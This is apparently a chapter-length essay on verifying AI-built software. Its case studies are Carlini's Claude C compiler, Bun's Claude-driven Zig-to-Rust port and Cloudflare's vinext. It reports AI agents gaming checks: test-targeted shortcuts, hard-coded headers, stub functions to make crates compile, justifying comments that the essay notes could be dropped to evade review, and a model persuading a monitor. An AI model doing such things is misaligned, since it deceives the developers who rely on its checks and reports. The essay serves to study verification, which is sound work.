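Near the end of the project, Claude began to break existing features almost every time it added a new one. Carlini added a continuous integration pipeline and stricter enforcement to keep changes that broke existing code out of the shared version. The problem probably appeared late because there was little to break early on. Most features in a compiler depend on the same code, so each addition puts more of the earlier work at risk.

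Even with the gate, new features and bug fixes still frequently broke existing functionality, according to Carlini's list of remaining limits. He also reports that he tried hard to fix several of those limits, without full success. A gate can keep out a harmful change, but the agent still has to find a change that adds the feature without breaking anything. If it can't, the program stays intact but work on the feature stalls. A gate also blocks only the regressions that its tests detect.

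### Output for a model to read

Carlini had to keep reminding himself that he was writing the test harness for Claude and not for himself. A developer can skim thousands of lines of test output, but for a language model, every printed line takes up context window space needed for the code and the problem. The harness therefore printed a few lines at most and saved the details in log files, which Claude could search when it needed them.

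The format of those files mattered too. Programmers and coding agents often search text with grep, a tool that prints each line containing a given word. If a log has ERROR on one line and the reason, such as "expected 7, got 0", on the next, a search for ERROR prints only the first line. Carlini wanted both on the same line, so that one search would return every failure with its cause. The harness also calculated totals in advance so that Claude didn't have to count passes and failures itself.

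Every session began in a new container with no memory of earlier work. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed README files (introductory notes for a folder of code) and progress files, and to update them often. When stuck on a bug, an agent would often keep a list of failed approaches so that a later session could avoid repeating them. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by an experienced compiler writer, found a README in each of 32 source folders, averaging 560 lines. The reviewer guessed that they were edited versions of the human team's prompts, but Carlini's instruction to keep detailed READMEs is a simpler explanation.

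Claude also can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests if left alone. The harness printed progress only occasionally, to save space in the model's context, and included a default fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

These choices all make sense, but Carlini did not compare runs with and without them, so the evidence for each is one developer's experience with one model. A later model with a larger context window or a clock might not need all of them.

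### Why each agent keeps its own sample

The fast mode used the same sample of tests every time for a given agent, so a test that passed before an edit and failed after it pointed to a regression. Suppose the compiler passes 95% of 1,000 tests, and an agent runs 100 of them before and after an edit. With a new random sample each time, the number of passes could easily drop from 96 to 93 just because the second sample included more of the tests that already failed.

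Different agents had different samples because a single shared one would leave 90% or 99% of the tests out of everyone's fast runs. Carlini says that in this way Claude still covers all the files. Independent random samples don't guarantee that. If each sample includes a share s of the tests, one agent misses a given test with probability 1 − s, and all 16 miss it with probability (1 − s)¹⁶. The chance that at least one agent runs it is therefore

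P(covered) = 1 − (1 − s)¹⁶

This gives 81.5% for samples of 10% and 14.9% for samples of 1%. In a suite of 1,000 tests, the 10% samples would together miss about 185 tests, and the 1% samples would miss about 851.

| Probability | 10% samples | 1% samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one of 16 agents runs a given test | 81.5% | 14.9% |
| One agent's sample catches a regression that breaks 1 test | 10.0% | 1.0% |
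| One agent's sample catches a regression that breaks 20 tests | 87.8% | 18.2% |

If the harness assigned each of the sixteen agents a fixed slice of the tests, 10% slices could cover the whole suite, but 1% slices would cover at most 16%. Coverage would also grow if the harness drew a new sample for each session and kept it fixed within that session. After 300 sessions with 1% samples, a given test would have a 95% chance of having run at least once. Carlini doesn't describe in that much detail how the harness chose the samples.

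The second and third rows matter more to an agent deciding whether its edit is safe. The other agents' test samples don't help it then, because they run on other copies of the code. They can reveal a bug from the edit only after it has been merged, when someone else has to trace the bug's source. A fast mode like this suits frequent checks during editing, but the final gate needs the full suite.

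### GCC as oracle for the Linux kernel

Having many agents stopped helping when they began compiling the Linux kernel. Unlike a test suite, which has hundreds of separate results, the kernel either works or doesn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini divided the problem with the help of GCC. The kernel consists of thousands of C files, and a compiler translates each one separately before a program called a linker joins the results. Different compilers can therefore handle different files of the same kernel. GCC was already able to build a working one, so the agents could trust its share of the files. The new test harness worked as follows:

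1. It chose a random set of files for Claude's compiler and compiled the rest, most of the kernel, with GCC.
2. It joined all the files into one kernel and checked whether that kernel worked.
3. If it worked, the current problem lay outside the chosen set.
4. If it failed, the harness compiled some of the chosen files with GCC instead and tried again, which narrowed down the files that could be at fault.

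Suppose the set has 256 files and Claude's compiler miscompiles one of them. Compiling half of the set with GCC instead shows which half contains the bad file, and repeating this on the half that contains it isolates the file in eight steps. The agent then has one file to study instead of a kernel that won't start. Each agent began with a different random set, so the agents tended to find different bugs and could work in parallel again.

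Most oracles in this field supply an expected output, but GCC supplied working compiled files. The test was whether the program still ran when some of those files were replaced with ones compiled by Claude's compiler. This is a weaker check on each file than it may seem, because a mistake in code that never runs during the test, such as the driver for a device the machine doesn't have, would go unnoticed.

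Even after each file compiled with Claude's compiler worked on its own in a kernel otherwise built with GCC, some pairs of files failed together. Carlini gives no example, but this could happen if the compiler added a helper function with the same public name to certain files. Any two of those files would clash, though each would work alone. Repeated halving can't reliably find such a pair, because once the two files fall into different halves, each half works when tested alone and the search can't narrow any further.

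Carlini used delta debugging for these cases, which systematically shrinks a failing set to the parts that cause the failure. It tests smaller groups alone, but also removes one group at a time from the full set and checks whether the rest still fails. If it does, the removed group isn't needed to cause the failure and can be left out. This shrinks the set without separating the two files that cause the failure, until only they are left.

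### What the finished compiler can do

Carlini reports that the compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture tests. It can also compile the game Doom and several large programs, including the databases PostgreSQL and Redis and the video software FFmpeg. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had built a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Passing the suites was therefore a poor guide to real use, so it was worth adding whole programs to the checks.

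The $20,000 covers only the model's usage fees. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* notes that it excludes the cost of training the model, Carlini's own labour, and the decades of work that went into the test suites and GCC.

The compiler still depends on GCC in places. An x86 PC starts booting Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this stage. Carlini discloses this, writing that Claude "simply cheats here", and the other two processor families don't need the workaround. A test that checks only whether the kernel boots can't detect such a substitution. GCC had to stay on the machine because the test harness needed it.

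Carlini also used GCC's linker and its assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, for his demonstration because Claude's own versions were still unreliable. His use of GCC's tools may explain why an outsider got a different result a few days later. In harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), Claude's compiler translated all 2,844 C files of a standard Linux 6.9 build without reporting an error, but the linker then found 40,784 undefined references and produced no kernel. The compiled files contained faulty entries for some of the kernel's internal tables.

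Another limit Carlini reports is that the compiler's programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. A test on harshanu.space compared SQLite builds from the two compilers on 42 database operations. The unoptimised GCC build took 10.3 seconds, while the build from Claude's compiler took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long. Both gave the same query results.

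That ratio is a poor guide to typical code, because a single query took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total. The other operations together were roughly 12 times slower than in the GCC version. harshanu.space attributes the slow query to inefficient code repeated about a billion times. However, the GCC version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion steps. The SQLite built with Claude's compiler probably ran the query by a different, much slower method, which would make this a translation bug and not just slow code. Comparing query results can't reveal such a bug, because both methods give the right answer.

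Tests can miss a lack of optimisation for the same reason. A test that only compares a program's answers with the right ones passes whether or not the compiler has optimised the program. Compilers let the user request more optimisation with a setting, but harshanu.space found that Claude's compiler accepts the setting and produces an identical file. Shape of Code found code for one standard optimisation, which avoids calculating the same expression twice, but saw no effect in the machine code from a few trials. One of the 16 agents was assigned to make the output efficient, and it needed a check on something other than correct answers, such as a limit on running time.

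### Lattner's review and Regehr's random programs

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and Clang, the C compiler built on it. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls the project a milestone. He is impressed that Claude kept a coherent structure across a large system, and compares the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He sees nothing new in the design, which closely follows LLVM, and says Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC from its training data into Rust. Carlini had called the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Shape of Code searched for a selection of the compiler's comments elsewhere and found no matches, which is evidence against word-for-word copying but not against translation.

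Lattner learned most from the compiler's mistakes. Several design choices suggested to him that Claude had worked towards passing tests rather than towards general solutions. He gives three examples. The part that generates machine code is basic and badly organised, and the optimiser rereads the finished assembly text instead of using the compiler's internal representation of the program. The parser, which analyses the structure of the source code, handles errors poorly and gets some unusual cases wrong. The compiler also doesn't seem to read the system's header files, which declare the standard functions and are harder to process than ordinary code. Instead, it hard-codes the declarations its tests need.

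He considers the last fault the most serious, because it suggests that the compiler won't work well beyond its test suite. An early user report fits this. According to harshanu.space, the "Hello world" example from the project's own instructions failed on fresh installs of two common Linux systems because the compiler couldn't find two standard header files.

John Regehr (2026) ran experiments on the same question. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random but valid C programs to find compiler bugs. YARPGen computes in advance what each program should print, whereas testers using Csmith have to compile each program with two compilers and compare the results. Other users had reported that Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen without warning.

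Regehr ran YARPGen against the compiler, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug, with a regression test for each one. One bug involved unsigned numbers. These can't be negative in C, so minus 8 wraps around to a very large number, but the compiler could treat such a value as negative when it calculated it in advance. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith revealed no errors.

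The Csmith result is the stronger of the two because Codex had only worked on failures found with YARPGen, so Csmith served as a held-out test. With no failures in 200,000 trials, the error rate on programs of this kind is below about 0.0015% with 95% confidence, compared with 14% in the first small sample. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised to its original tests that nobody could extend it to C in general. If it had been, eleven fixes would not have been enough. Lattner's criticism of the header files still stands, but the compiler's faults in handling the core language were shallow. Regehr compares them to the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and says that a serious compiler wouldn't contain them.

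*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a later project that added this kind of test to the agents' own checks. The agents built another C compiler in 123 hours with a harness that generated and ran Csmith programs. The compiler passed all 220 cases in one external suite and 32 of 36 in another. Using Csmith this way can help agents find errors, but because the test is then visible to them, a clean Csmith result for that compiler would be weaker evidence than it was for Regehr.

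### Programs that should not compile

Random valid programs can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues examined this by running SpecBench's C compiler tests on Claude's finished compiler, which nobody had developed against their benchmark. The compiler passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for AIDE's runs on the same task.

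The held-out tests are the 61 invalid programs, 88 programs that combine features, and 150 from the GCC torture tests. Claude's compiler handled over 97% of the valid combinations correctly. At that rate, no more than about seven of its 50 failures can have been on valid programs, so it must have accepted at least 43 or so of the 61 invalid ones. The programs it accepted include one that passes three values to a function with two parameters, one that defines the same variable twice, and one that uses `break`, the command for leaving a loop, outside any loop.

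The 14.5-point gap understates the difference between old and new tests. The agents had worked with the GCC torture tests, so half of the held-out set wasn't new to them. Zhao and colleagues say that the compiler passes the whole torture suite. If so, it passed 99 of the other 149 tests, or 66%, and the gap on those is about 31 points. The size of the gap also depends on how many invalid programs the benchmark's designers chose to include.

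Shape of Code independently found the same weakness by trying examples from a book on the C standard. The compiler supported many rare features but accepted arithmetic on whole data structures and repeated declarations of the same name. The review attributes this to the training data, since published source code mostly compiles and so contains few of the errors a compiler must report. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the torture suite, which checks that correct programs give correct results but not that incorrect programs cause an error. Both explanations could be true, but a developer can remove only the second cause. The other checks had the same gap, because Linux and SQLite are also valid programs.

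Zhao and colleagues conclude more broadly that reward hacking also affects careful development under human guidance. This conclusion depends on a description of the project that differs from Carlini's. They say that Claude built the compiler "under continuous human supervision" and entirely against the torture suite. Carlini reports that the agents worked without active human intervention, with checks that included several suites and many real programs. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) quotes a commenter who took a position between the two, saying that an engineer still had to keep redesigning tests, build the CI and find a way around the kernel problem. The commenter's account best fits Carlini's own description. He supervised the verifier closely but hardly supervised the code, so the result is weak evidence about projects in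 which people review the code.

The accounts also differ on the compiler's size. Zhao and colleagues give 186,000 lines, not 100,000. Shape of Code reports 351 files averaging 531 lines, which also comes to about 186,000, but gives the total as 106,000. The lower figures may leave out comments and blank lines.

*Physics Is All You Need* (2026), which adapts Carlini's method to scientific software, argues that a compiler is the ideal case for the method because comparison with GCC fully captures what a compiler has to do. In the physics project, by contrast, an agent added an arbitrary correction factor that passed every automated test but was physically wrong. The invalid programs show that the argument about compilers is only partly right. GCC rejects all of them, so it could have supplied the correct answer, but the test harness never gave it such a program. Developers could have made some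 by taking valid tests, breaking one rule in each and keeping those that GCC rejected. According to Shape of Code, a free collection of tests exists for the 80 sections of the C standard that list such rules.

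## Bun's port from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, which he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner already had a verifier for the translation, whereas Carlini had to assemble one from many sources.

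Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. His post is the main source on the port, so most of what follows is a company's account of its own product and model.

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once, and after 11 days Sumner merged a Rust version that passed Bun's whole test suite. The model usage would have cost an outside customer about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

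### A stricter compiler

Bun's JavaScript engine frees the memory of JavaScript values automatically, but Zig programmers have to free the rest themselves. The program leaks memory if they forget, and it can crash if they free memory twice or use it after freeing it. Bun kept having these bugs, even though its developers ran the test suite on every change with a tool that detects memory errors.

Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use freed memory or free it twice, and it inserts the clean-up code automatically. The port therefore also gave Bun a stricter verifier, which catches these mistakes before any test runs. But Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for some of the checks themselves. About 4% of the new code is inside unsafe blocks, and most of these are a single line, such as a call to a C library.

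Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure and changed its behaviour as little as possible. The new code would still look familiar to the team, and anyone could check a Rust file against the Zig file it came from. He chose to translate everything at once because a gradual port would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages.

### Tests that can judge either version

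Bun's own tests are written in TypeScript and use Bun from the outside, as its users do. A test might give Bun a configuration file to read and check the values that come back. It doesn't refer to any function in Bun's Zig code, so the same test works on both the Zig version and the Rust one. The Pylint test in SWE-bench, by contrast, imported a helper function by name. If Bun's tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and they could have made the same mistake in a test and in the code it checks.

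Bun's tests still depended on the ported code in one way, because they run on Bun's own test runner, which was also ported. A faulty runner could skip tests or report failures as passes. PHP's test script had the same weakness in GenProg's experiments. Before merging, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running and that the runner wasn't skipping them. He reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests in 4,174 files and made 1,386,826 assertions (individual comparisons with an expected result). The macOS and Windows runs each made more than a million assertions.

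That claim could be true even if some tests were edited. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from May, mentions critics who said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. It gives no examples, and some edits would have been justified. One existing test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack memory. The Rust version needed less stack memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. This was a false reject because the test treated a limit of the old program as a requirement. Adding more levels of nesting would be a fair correction. Bun's code is public, so anyone could check the critics' claim by comparing the test files before and after the port.

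### Reviewers told to find faults

Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes as about 600 lines long. One of its rules bans Rust's standard functions for reading files, because Bun makes its own requests to the operating system. Agents wrote a second file that recorded how long the memory behind each field of Bun's data structures stays valid. Rust's compiler needs this information, and the Zig code doesn't state it.

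Sumner first tried the process on three of the 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated a file, two others compared the result with the original and the guides, and a fourth applied their corrections. He divided the work the same way in most later stages. Claude Code's dynamic workflows feature started the sessions and passed results between them.

The reviewing agents worked in their own context windows and received none of the author's reasoning. They were told to assume the code was wrong and find out how. Sumner says a reviewer got only the change, although reviewers in the translation stage must also have had the Zig file to compare it with. He compares this to human code review, where authors want their own work accepted. *ImpossibleBench* gives some support for hiding the author's reasoning, since it reports that Claude Opus 4.1 persuaded a monitoring model with an argument about backward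 compatibility.

One fault that a reviewer found was in the code for closing a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. The new code called a C library, which closes the pipe a moment later and needs the pipe's memory until then, but Rust would have freed that memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with memory it receives. The fix stopped Rust from freeing the memory.

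Sumner describes three faults that the reviewers caught, but gives no figures for how many they missed or how often they objected to correct code. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code were copies of the same model, so they may have overlooked some of the same faults. A separate context window keeps the writer's argument from influencing the reviewer, but it doesn't give the reviewer new knowledge of Rust.

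When agents repeatedly went wrong, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began running git commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work. He banned those commands and any slow ones, then divided the agents among four copies of the project. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

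### Compiler errors as a task list

Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit. Sumner wanted about 100 separate units, which Rust calls crates, so that the new version would compile faster. Two crates can't depend on each other, so agents first had to move code to remove circular dependencies. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors.

These errors worked as a task list because each one pointed to a place in the code. For each crate, the workflow ran the compiler's check once, grouped the errors by file and saved them for the agents. Sixteen teams of four agents could then work on different errors at the same time. The agents didn't rerun the check while they worked, because doing so would have interfered with the others' work. Gergely reports that this stage ran from midnight until 11:30 a.m., while Sumner and his colleagues slept.

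Carlini's agents had used failing tests in much the same way. Sumner's agents couldn't yet, since no test can run until the program compiles. Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile, and some agents responded by replacing functions that had errors. They put in stubs, which have the right name and types but don't do the work. The compiler accepts stubs because it checks that the parts of a program fit together, but not that each part does its job.

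The agents had done what the instruction literally asked for, so whether this was reward hacking depends on the definition. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to defend it and to have the code fixed instead. He says the stubs and the comments stopped within a few hours.

The rule works only if agents keep explaining their stubs in comments. An agent could comply by leaving out the comment and keeping the stub, and a model trained against such a rule might learn to do that. In Bun's port, the agents only received the rule as an instruction, and they had other checks to pass. A reviewer could still notice an empty function, and many of the remaining stubs would fail once the tests ran.

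### From the first command to six platforms

Once the code compiled, the next goal was for Bun to print its version number. At first the linker couldn't join the compiled parts, and then the program crashed on startup. The agents then tried Bun's commands one by one. They saved the stack trace from each crash (a list of the functions that were running at the time) and used it as the next task. The most important command was `bun test`, which they needed for everything that followed.

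They then ran about 100 randomly chosen test files at a time on one machine and fixed the failures. Some of these tests start around 10,000 processes, write gigabytes of data or use up all the machine's network connections. Asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, so Sumner had the operating system limit how much memory and processor time the tests could use. The machine still crashed several times.

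The last check was CI on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Linux passed completely a day and a half later, and Windows was the last to pass.

Sumner's chart of the CI builds suggests why he waited for all six platforms to pass in the same build. Platforms that had passed often failed again. At least three builds passed on every platform, but four later consecutive builds failed on all of them before the final one passed on 14 May. Unreliable tests could explain some of the isolated failures, but probably not those four builds. Agents were removing duplicate code and reducing unsafe code during this period, so the test suite may have caught mistakes in that work. If Sumner had accepted each platform's first pass as final, he could have merged those mistakes.

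### How 19 regressions passed the tests

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions caused by the port, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One was in Bun's development server, which updates a web page while a programmer edits its code. The server keeps a record of files to reload. One line both added a file to the record and checked that the file was in the expected position. In simplified form, the two versions were:

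```
// Zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call inside its brackets always runs. Rust's `debug_assert!` also runs the call in debug builds, which programmers use during development, but in release builds, which users receive, the compiler leaves out the whole line to save time. This is harmless if the line only checks something, but this line also added a file to the server's records. Release builds never added the file, so live updates failed in some projects that use React, a library for building web pages. A correct translation would add the file first, save the result and then check it.

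The earlier checks were poorly suited to finding this mistake. The line compiles, and to a reviewer it looks almost identical to the original code. It also works correctly in a debug build, and Sumner mentions that the agents ran tests on debug builds. Only a test of a release build could have caught it, and that test would have had to trigger a particular kind of reload in a React project.

Another regression came from a placeholder. Bun keeps long file names in a list and stores any overflow in blocks. In the Zig version, each block had room for 2,048 names. The translating agent used 64 and left a comment calling it a stand-in until a later phase. Nobody replaced it, and the maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, which triggered an older bug that the agents had copied from Zig, where Bun tried to write just past the end of a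 table. Rust stopped the program, whereas the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have overwritten other memory.

The placeholder resembles the stubs that Sumner's rule was meant to stop. The agent probably wrote it during the first translation, before the rule existed, and reviewers who see only new changes have no reason to return to it. The placeholder also works in any small project. A test would need more than 270,000 file names to reveal the problem, but somebody could have found it much more easily by searching the code for comments about work left for later.

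Two other regressions involved rarer inputs or less visible effects. Bun's Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, but the Rust replacement crashed on those files. A change in when Bun processed colour codes added a stray letter to some displayed package names, so `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`.

The number of assertions is a poor measure of the suite's chance of catching such faults. The Linux run made about 23 assertions per test, but many assertions about one situation still cover only that situation. Bun's developers had also written the tests for the Zig version, where the code inside an assertion always ran, so they had no reason to check that it did. The suite's false-accept rate could therefore be low for mistakes people usually make in Zig and higher for mistakes introduced by translation. Running the old and new versions on the same fresh inputs would have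 tested for differences more directly, but Sumner's account doesn't mention such a comparison. The count of 19 regressions also includes only those that somebody noticed.

### Fuzzing after the merge

After the merge, the team added fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs to make software fail. Bun's fuzzer is coverage-guided, meaning that it alters existing inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It runs continuously on Bun's parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript, TypeScript, CSS and YAML. When it finds a bug, it sends the input to Claude, which proposes a fix and a way to reproduce the bug, and a person reviews the proposal. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes.

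A fuzzer that only looks for crashes or memory errors doesn't need an expected output for each input, so it can try far more inputs than developers could write tests for. But it can't detect a parser bug that only produces wrong output. This fuzzing would probably not have found any of the four regressions described above, since none of them was in a parser.

The team also completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool. CI now runs Miri on a growing part of the code. Miri executes Rust code step by step and looks for memory errors that the compiler can't rule out. It is especially useful for the unsafe blocks.

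### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, responded the day after Sumner's post with *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He describes the argument for merging the port as a claim that the tests would catch everything, and asks why, in that case, the Zig version had so many bugs: "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" He finds it implausible that the same tests would be enough for a million lines of unreviewed, machine-written code.

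Kelley has a stake in the dispute, since Bun left his language, Zig, and he writes that relations between the two projects had already broken down. He also overstates Sumner's position. Sumner relied on the reviewing agents as well as the tests, expected some regressions and did not consider the merged code ready for release. The word "unreviewed" is only partly accurate, and only for human review. Sumner read a lot of the Rust code next to the Zig original but doesn't claim to have read all of it.

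Still, the objection is right that passing the tests couldn't show that the Rust version had no memory bugs, since the same tests had missed memory bugs in the Zig version. Passing was better evidence for the narrower claim that the new version behaved like the old one in the situations the tests covered. For memory bugs, Sumner relied mainly on Rust's compiler, which Kelley's argument leaves out. Neither the tests nor the compiler was good at finding code that was valid Rust but meant something different from the Zig original, and most of the 19 regressions were of this kind.

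Sumner and Kelley also disagree about how the Zig version was tested. Sumner writes that the team already fuzzed Bun around the clock, while Kelley says Bun's developers told him in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. The two could be describing different periods, but neither gives dates.

Sumner doesn't appear to have answered Kelley publicly. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing the guides, the trial run, the reviewers and the successive checks. This reasonably answers the accusation of carelessness, but it doesn't address Kelley's question about the tests.

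Supporters of the port also disagree about what it proves. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer whom Gergely quotes, takes it as confirmation that Fable is best at focused tasks with "clear reward functions". Paul Dix, in an essay Willison quotes, argues that AI can produce and refine very complex software if people can build a verification system for it, and he rejects the idea that the port was easy because Claude had an oracle. Hashimoto's point fits the evidence from Bun better, because Sumner already had most of his verifier in the form of a working program and years of tests for it. Gergely likewise says anyone repeating the method would need an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code.

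### The record since July

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, checked his own copy in July and found the names of 563 of Bun's Rust files in it. Claude Code is a demanding test because so many people use it, but it is one application and doesn't use every part of Bun.

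The stable release, Bun 1.4, took longer, coming out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written before the release by Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, beginning with 7 July. The 11 days therefore cover only the time it took to pass the tests, not the time it took to produce a version for general use. Part of the delay may have been unrelated to the port, because the team was also adding many features. Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open proposals for changes to Bun and about 15,800 commits by its bot in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner. At that rate, people can read only a fraction of the changes, so the project depends even more on its automatic checks.

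According to *Bun 1.4* (Sumner et al., 2026), the release fixed over 2,900 issues, but that figure covers all fixes since version 1.3, so it is weak evidence about the port. More relevantly, CI now runs 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to replace. Because the Node.js developers wrote those tests for their own program, the tests can expose gaps in the ones Bun's developers wrote.

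Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the release notes for the 4 September update, lists 202 fixed issues. At least five are regressions that first appeared in 1.4.0. In one, Bun threw an error instead of deleting a folder and its contents. In another, a program could exit before its network connection opened. It is unclear from the notes whether these regressions came from the port or from later work, so they can't simply be added to the 19.

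The team has since used a stronger check on another translation. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) presents a port of Microsoft's type checker for TypeScript, which finds mismatched kinds of data before a program runs. By 10 October, the port passed all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance checks. Sumner writes that such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex, so the team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and ran both checkers on each. The results matched only if both checkers reported every error with the same error code, in the same file and at the same line and column.

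## LibJS, vinext and zlib: checking a rewrite against the original

The comparison of the two TypeScript checkers is an example of differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and treats any difference as a possible fault, so nobody has to write down the expected results first. In February 2026, three other groups described AI-assisted rewrites of existing software, each with a different main check. Cloudflare used conventional tests to check its rebuild of the web framework Next.js. The Ladybird browser project required identical output from its old and new code. The developers of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, proved a theorem about their version of the zlib compression library. Each group wrote the main account of its own rewrite.

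### One function under three checks

Suppose a team rewrites a small function, `encode`, that replaces each run of the same letter with its length and the letter, so "aaab" becomes "3a1b". A second function, `decode`, reverses this. The old `encode` has a bug: it writes only the last digit of the length, so a run of twelve a's becomes "2a", which decodes to two a's.

An example test checks that `encode("aaab")` returns "3a1b". The old function passes despite its bug, and so would a function that always returned "3a1b".

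An identical-output check runs the old and new versions on many texts and compares the results. It would soon expose the function that always returns the same answer. But the old version wrongly returns "2a" for a run of twelve a's, so if any of the texts contains such a run, a correct new version fails the check because its output differs.

A round-trip theorem states that `decode(encode(text)) = text` for every text. This is false for the old function, because twelve a's come back as two. It is true for a new version that writes the twelve a's as "9a3a". It is also true for a pair of functions that both return the text unchanged, but the example test would reject that pair.

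### vinext: building to another framework's tests

Next.js is a framework for building websites with React, made by Vercel, a hosting company that competes with Cloudflare. Cloudflare wanted a version that was easier to run on its own servers. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes how he directed Claude to write one. He made the first commit on 13 February and finished in under a week. The work took more than 800 agent sessions and cost about $1,100 in model usage.

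The result, vinext, reimplements the Next.js interface that websites rely on, using a different build tool, rather than translating Next.js itself. A developer should therefore be able to switch without changing the website's code. Faulkner reports that vinext covers 94% of the Next.js 16 interface, but a covered feature can still behave differently from the original in unusual cases.

Next.js has thousands of end-to-end tests, and Cloudflare ported some of them as a specification it could automatically check vinext against. In total, vinext had over 1,700 smaller tests and 380 browser tests. Faulkner defined a task, Claude wrote the code and its tests, and the test suite ran. If everything passed, Faulkner merged the change. Otherwise, Claude received the error output and tried again. Other agents reviewed the changes and responded to review comments.

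Faulkner writes that some changes were wrong because Claude had confidently built something that didn't match Next.js, and that he regularly had to redirect the model. He calls vinext experimental and advises caution, though one customer was already using it for a beta version of a US government website.

### Security flaws that the tests missed

Soon after the release, Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, reported seven security flaws in vinext, two of them critical. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026), published on 27 February, lists the 24 flaws left after its author checked 45 findings from an AI scanner by hand. Hacktron sells such scans, and Vercel had an interest in discrediting a rival. The list includes five findings of low or negligible severity, and many of the 24 share a cause. However, Vercel and Hacktron independently found some of the same flaws, and Cloudflare fixed them.

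The worst flaw could give one visitor another visitor's session. vinext needs to keep each request's data separate while the server handles several at once. The method Claude had chosen wasn't available on Cloudflare's servers, so the code fell back on a single shared record. If one request paused, the next could overwrite the record, and the first would continue with the wrong visitor's data. The tests passed because they sent one request at a time.

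Another flaw involved decoding web addresses. Browsers can write the letter "a" as `%61` and the percent sign as `%25`, so `/%2561dmin` becomes `/%61dmin` after one round of decoding and `/admin` after two. vinext decoded the address once before checking whether the visitor had to log in, and again before choosing the page. The login check was therefore applied to `/%61dmin`, which doesn't begin with `/admin`, and it let the visitor through to the admin page. Each piece of code worked as intended, and a test of either one alone would have passed.

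A third flaw came from missing a rule that Hacktron says Next.js follows but doesn't document. When a request carries login details, Next.js keeps the response out of the shared cache. vinext stored responses by address, method and request body but ignored the login details, so the first user's profile could go to everyone who asked for the same address. PentesterLab (2026) discusses similar flaws in programs that read web addresses and argues that developers learned such rules from past attacks and never wrote them into a specification.

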